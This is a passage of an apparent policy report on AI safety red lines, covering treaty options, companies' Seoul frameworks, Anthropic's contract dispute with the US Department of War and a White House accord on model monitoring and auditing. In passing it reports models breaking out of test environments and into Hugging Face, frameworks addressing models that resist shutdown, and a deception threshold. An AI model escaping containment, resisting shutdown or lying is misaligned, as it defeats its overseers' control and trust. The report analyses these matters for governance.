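A broad treaty would cover many red lines and create a body to check compliance. Its supporters can argue that the dangers are connected, since a model that can hack well is also better able to escape from its developer's computers. A broad negotiation would also let countries trade concessions, so a country that cares most about disinformation could accept limits on self-improving AI in return for help with disinformation. A single inspectorate could examine a model once for several dangers.

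Every subject added to an agreement gives somebody another reason to refuse it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a much narrower agreement at the UN, a ban on biological weapons made with AI. Almost every government fears such weapons, and a pathogen that spreads between people could return to the country that released it.

Taken literally, the ban already exists, because the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents for hostile purposes "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes production with AI. It also requires each state to prevent such weapons on its own territory. A new agreement would add something only if it explained what that duty means for AI. It might require governments to have models tested for how much they help novices make biological weapons, block the release of any model that fails, and screen orders for synthetic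 DNA.

The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectors. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 when the US rejected the draft. But Trump has been more willing to cooperate on biological weapons. He told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the US would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. His rejection of global control of AI therefore does not rule out every agreement on AI.

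The CCW talks show that a narrow subject does not guarantee agreement. Autonomous weapons are a single subject, with a draft text and a specialised forum, and states still could not agree to negotiate. The subject differs from nuclear launch decisions because powerful states want autonomous weapons. Before choosing a subject, a drafter should ask what each country with a veto would have to give up and whether its rivals could tell if it cheated.

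By this standard, AI help with biological weapons is the best subject for the next agreement. States lose little by denying terrorists this help, and testers can examine released models without seeing military secrets. A secret model in a government laboratory would be much harder to find. Recursive self-improvement is a far harder subject, because a country that stopped pursuing it might fall behind in everything AI can do, and most of the evidence of a breach would be inside a company.

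Narrow agreements also have a drawback, because governments that choose only lines nobody wants to cross may sign several treaties without restricting the most dangerous work. That is a reason to use the first agreement to build something later ones need, such as a shared team of testers with access to unreleased models. The leaders' call already includes a request for independent evaluators with that kind of access. A treaty on biological weapons could give these evaluators their first legal task, and states could add other dangers to their work once they trusted the results.

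The choice of forum matters as much as the subject. Three days after the Geneva conference ended, the ICRC's president, Spoljaric, told the Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*). In August she and Guterres had called the targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" in a joint appeal (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). But the US and Russia each have a veto in the Security Council, as they do in the CCW. The General Assembly decides by vote, so the 163 states that wanted negotiations could start them there without the five that did not.

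## How AI companies have acted on the statements

AI companies can limit their own work without a treaty. Several of their founders signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, twenty companies made promises about dangerous models at or after the 2024 summit in Seoul, and six signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. Many companies published what they had promised to, but some later loosened the promises that could have put them behind a competitor.

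### The founders who signed at Asilomar

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were among the early signatories, according to GeekWire. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX and co-chaired OpenAI, and Hassabis headed Google's DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and research director, also signed, as did Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* gives LeCun as an example of a signatory sceptical of existential risk.

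Principle 5, on race avoidance, called for developers to cooperate on safety but did not call for them to slow down. Their companies can therefore be judged fairly on whether they cooperated and whether they skimped on safety.

AI companies have cooperated to some extent. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's models. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed a public call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development. OpenAI also proposed a limit on perplexity as a shared rule.

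Companies have a worse record on cutting corners. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security while executives pressed for faster testing, months before its model broke into Hugging Face. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, so his signature had no bearing on that decision.

Musk's conduct is the hardest to reconcile with what he signed. In March 2023 he also signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out, and he launched it that July. He explained that xAI would try to "understand the universe" and prevent human extinction (Fortune, 2023).

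He had given a more general explanation six years earlier. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, quotes him as saying that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor that raced alone would crush them. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that cutting corners on safety was simply selfish and made sense only for people who expected to get most of the benefits of winning.

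Greene's account does not cover a developer who thinks its rivals are more dangerous than it is. Suppose the head of one laboratory believes that a rushed system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if she builds it and a 10% chance if her rival does. If she expects him to rush whatever she does, trying to win looks like the safer choice. Her rival trusts his own staff more than hers, so he reaches the same conclusion, and both rush despite their good intentions. They need a way to check each other's safety work, which the principle does not provide. Susan Craw, an AI professor, made much the same point to Conn, saying that the principle would be difficult to police except through people accepting it.

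Company leaders have been more willing to sign statements that impose no restrictions. Hassabis, Altman, Amodei and Sutskever all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction risk published in 2023. None of them had signed the pause letter two months earlier.

### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies made the commitments. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) later added others, including the chipmaker Nvidia, for a total of 20.

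Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* sets out the main promises. Each company would:

1. publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models
2. define in it the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated
3. describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds
4. not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them
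5. publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025

The fourth promise is the closest so many companies have come to accepting a red line. Unlike most scientists' statements, it limits what the signatories themselves may do. But each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so it has to stop only if it judges a risk to be intolerable.

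OpenAI's framework, for example, sets a "high" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model, and also during development if the model reaches a higher, "critical" threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI treated a new agent as high-risk in biology and added protections, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had taken similar precautions because it could not rule out that its new model had crossed a threshold. Both companies were following their own rules, which still allowed them to release the models.

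Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

### How well they kept the Seoul promises

Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the first days of February 2025, just before the summit in Paris. Samsung and Zhipu were among the eight that had not published one.

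At least four of the twelve have since changed their frameworks.

| Company | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| xAI | August 2025 | It replaced a draft with a final version |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It added a threshold for harmful manipulation and more on models that might resist being shut down |
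| Anthropic | February 2026 | It dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did |

A company has good reasons to revise thresholds as it learns more, and Google DeepMind's changes made its framework stricter. OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes matter more for the promise not to go ahead, because both made the company's restraint depend partly on competitors. OpenAI could lower its requirements only if it announced the change publicly and satisfied itself that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told Time magazine that a promise to stop alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Musk made the same argument in 2017, and it may be right about what one company can achieve. But making restraint depend on competitors also means that a threshold is least reliable when competition is most intense,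 which is when people would most want a company to observe it.

A company can set a threshold that is undemanding. For deception, the subject of one of the Beijing red lines, xAI decided that it could deploy a model that lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Companies generally failed to state a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or the level of capability at which they would pause development, the two things that would make the Seoul promise testable.

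The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the eight companies graded scored above a D for their plans to keep control of much more capable systems. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its grades carry less weight than a neutral body's would, but outside experts did the grading.

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 counted twelve companies that had published or updated a framework during 2025, and noted that most such efforts were still voluntary. It is harder to find out whether a company follows its framework than whether it has one. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are among the few assessments that drew on unpublished information.

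In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published a report on the model's safety. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the transparency promises it had made in Seoul. Google said that it had met its commitments. Anyone could see when the report came out, but the parliamentarians would probably have had no way to know if Google had misjudged whether a risk was tolerable.

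### Anthropic and the US Department of War

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US military could use its model, Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the refusal in detail.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense (which the government now calls the Department of War) agreed to a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

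That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do.

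On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called these concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other vendors, which had never raised them and would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because he would be treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

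Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade defence contractors to do business with the company.

The government's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight because they, unlike a company, answer to voters and courts for it. A commander also can't rely on software whose supplier might object to how he uses it. These are good reasons for the department to buy from somebody else, which Amodei had offered to help it do, but much weaker reasons to stop the company from selling to others.

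In court the government argued instead that Anthropic's hostility in the press meant the department could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She added that the department remained free to choose its suppliers.

Anthropic lost the second case, which concerned the department's separate exclusion of Claude under a different law, on the security of government purchasing. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's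 *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By then the ruling made little practical difference to the military's own use of Claude. MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, and a government lawyer expected it to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business's *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

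Anthropic kept a limit when doing so was expensive, which is the kind of evidence missing for the 2018 weapons pledge. Yet its limits were narrower than most scientists' red lines. The surveillance limit protected only Americans. The weapons limit depended on what Claude could do reliably, so it was closer to what this report calls a threshold, and a better model might have removed the objection. Both limits were also purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

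Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. It accepted the wording on lawful uses but said that the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If those terms hold, the department granted OpenAI much of what it had punished another company for requesting; otherwise, the military only changed suppliers. A limit that only one company observes mostly affects which company does the work. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute drew the same conclusion on the day of the deadline, arguing that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that legislators should write the two limits into law.

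On 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic published the revision that dropped its promise to stop training. The company was willing to lose a large customer over two uses of Claude but not to fall behind other developers. A refused contract costs a known amount, and Anthropic had other customers, but a company that stops training may lose its place at the frontier and with it any influence over how others build AI.

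### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Later reports name SpaceX instead, because it had bought xAI. Under the two-page text, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

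- **Internal controls** that monitor what a model can do and how well it follows its developer's intentions, in training and in use
- **An internal team** that checks whether these controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems it finds
- **An external auditor** or evaluator who makes an independent assessment
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of them

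Under the text, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". This is close to a behavioural red line and resembles the Beijing line on cyberattacks, but it allows companies to build models that hack on purpose.

The accord is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Duball, the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump still opposes federal legislation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start".

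On 3 December, the White House published the first deadlines, which the companies had agreed with its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
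| Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check than the Seoul commitments. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask six companies for the name of their auditor. The answer will reveal little about safety, though, because the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. The standards are internal, so each company could adopt a different minimum. The last commitment is only to aim to hold a meeting, so a company could fulfil it even if the meeting never takes place.

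The audits' value depends heavily on what the auditors may see and publish. Five days before the signing, civil society groups asked for auditors who could publish their findings, but under the accord the auditors report to the company's board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that nobody audits the auditors. Her own firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring them, but the objection is sound. A company that picks and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and without common standards outsiders can't compare the results. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models.

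### What the statements can take credit for

Scientists deserve some credit for companies' thresholds, but little of it belongs to their signed statements. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, with help from the research group that became METR, the month before the first IDAIS statement called for red lines. The idea therefore reached companies through researchers who worked with them directly. The Seoul summit then spread it. So many companies published frameworks just before the Paris deadline, which governments had arranged, that the deadline is the obvious explanation.

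Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. A framework published after that date is therefore weak evidence that a company cares about the commitments it signed in Seoul.

The views of customers and staff explain the dispute over Claude better than any of the scientists' statements do. Giving way would have damaged Anthropic's reputation for caution. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Amodei used the scientists' vocabulary when he called for "bright red lines" in an essay that January. But the limits had been in the contract from the start, and according to the court, they came from Anthropic's own testing and values.

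Several things besides scientists' statements pushed companies towards the White House accord. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments, and OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government had already agreed a voluntary framework with the main developers in August. Promising to police themselves may also have helped the companies delay stricter laws. Chen reports that 26 state attorneys general wanted Congress to legislate, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs that smaller competitors can't. Scientists had been asking for independent audits since the first IDAIS meeting in 2023, but no such agreement followed for three years. The incidents are the more likely reason for the 2026 accord, although the scientists'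 requests gave the companies and the government a remedy to adopt.

The safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 are harder to explain in these ways. No law required them, few customers had asked for them, and each company gave a competitor the chance to embarrass it. The tests are also almost exactly what principle 5 asked for. That does not prove the principle caused them, since many of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and could have thought of the idea independently. Letters or minutes from the planning of the tests would be better evidence of the principle's influence than the thousands of signatures on the Future of Life Institute's page.
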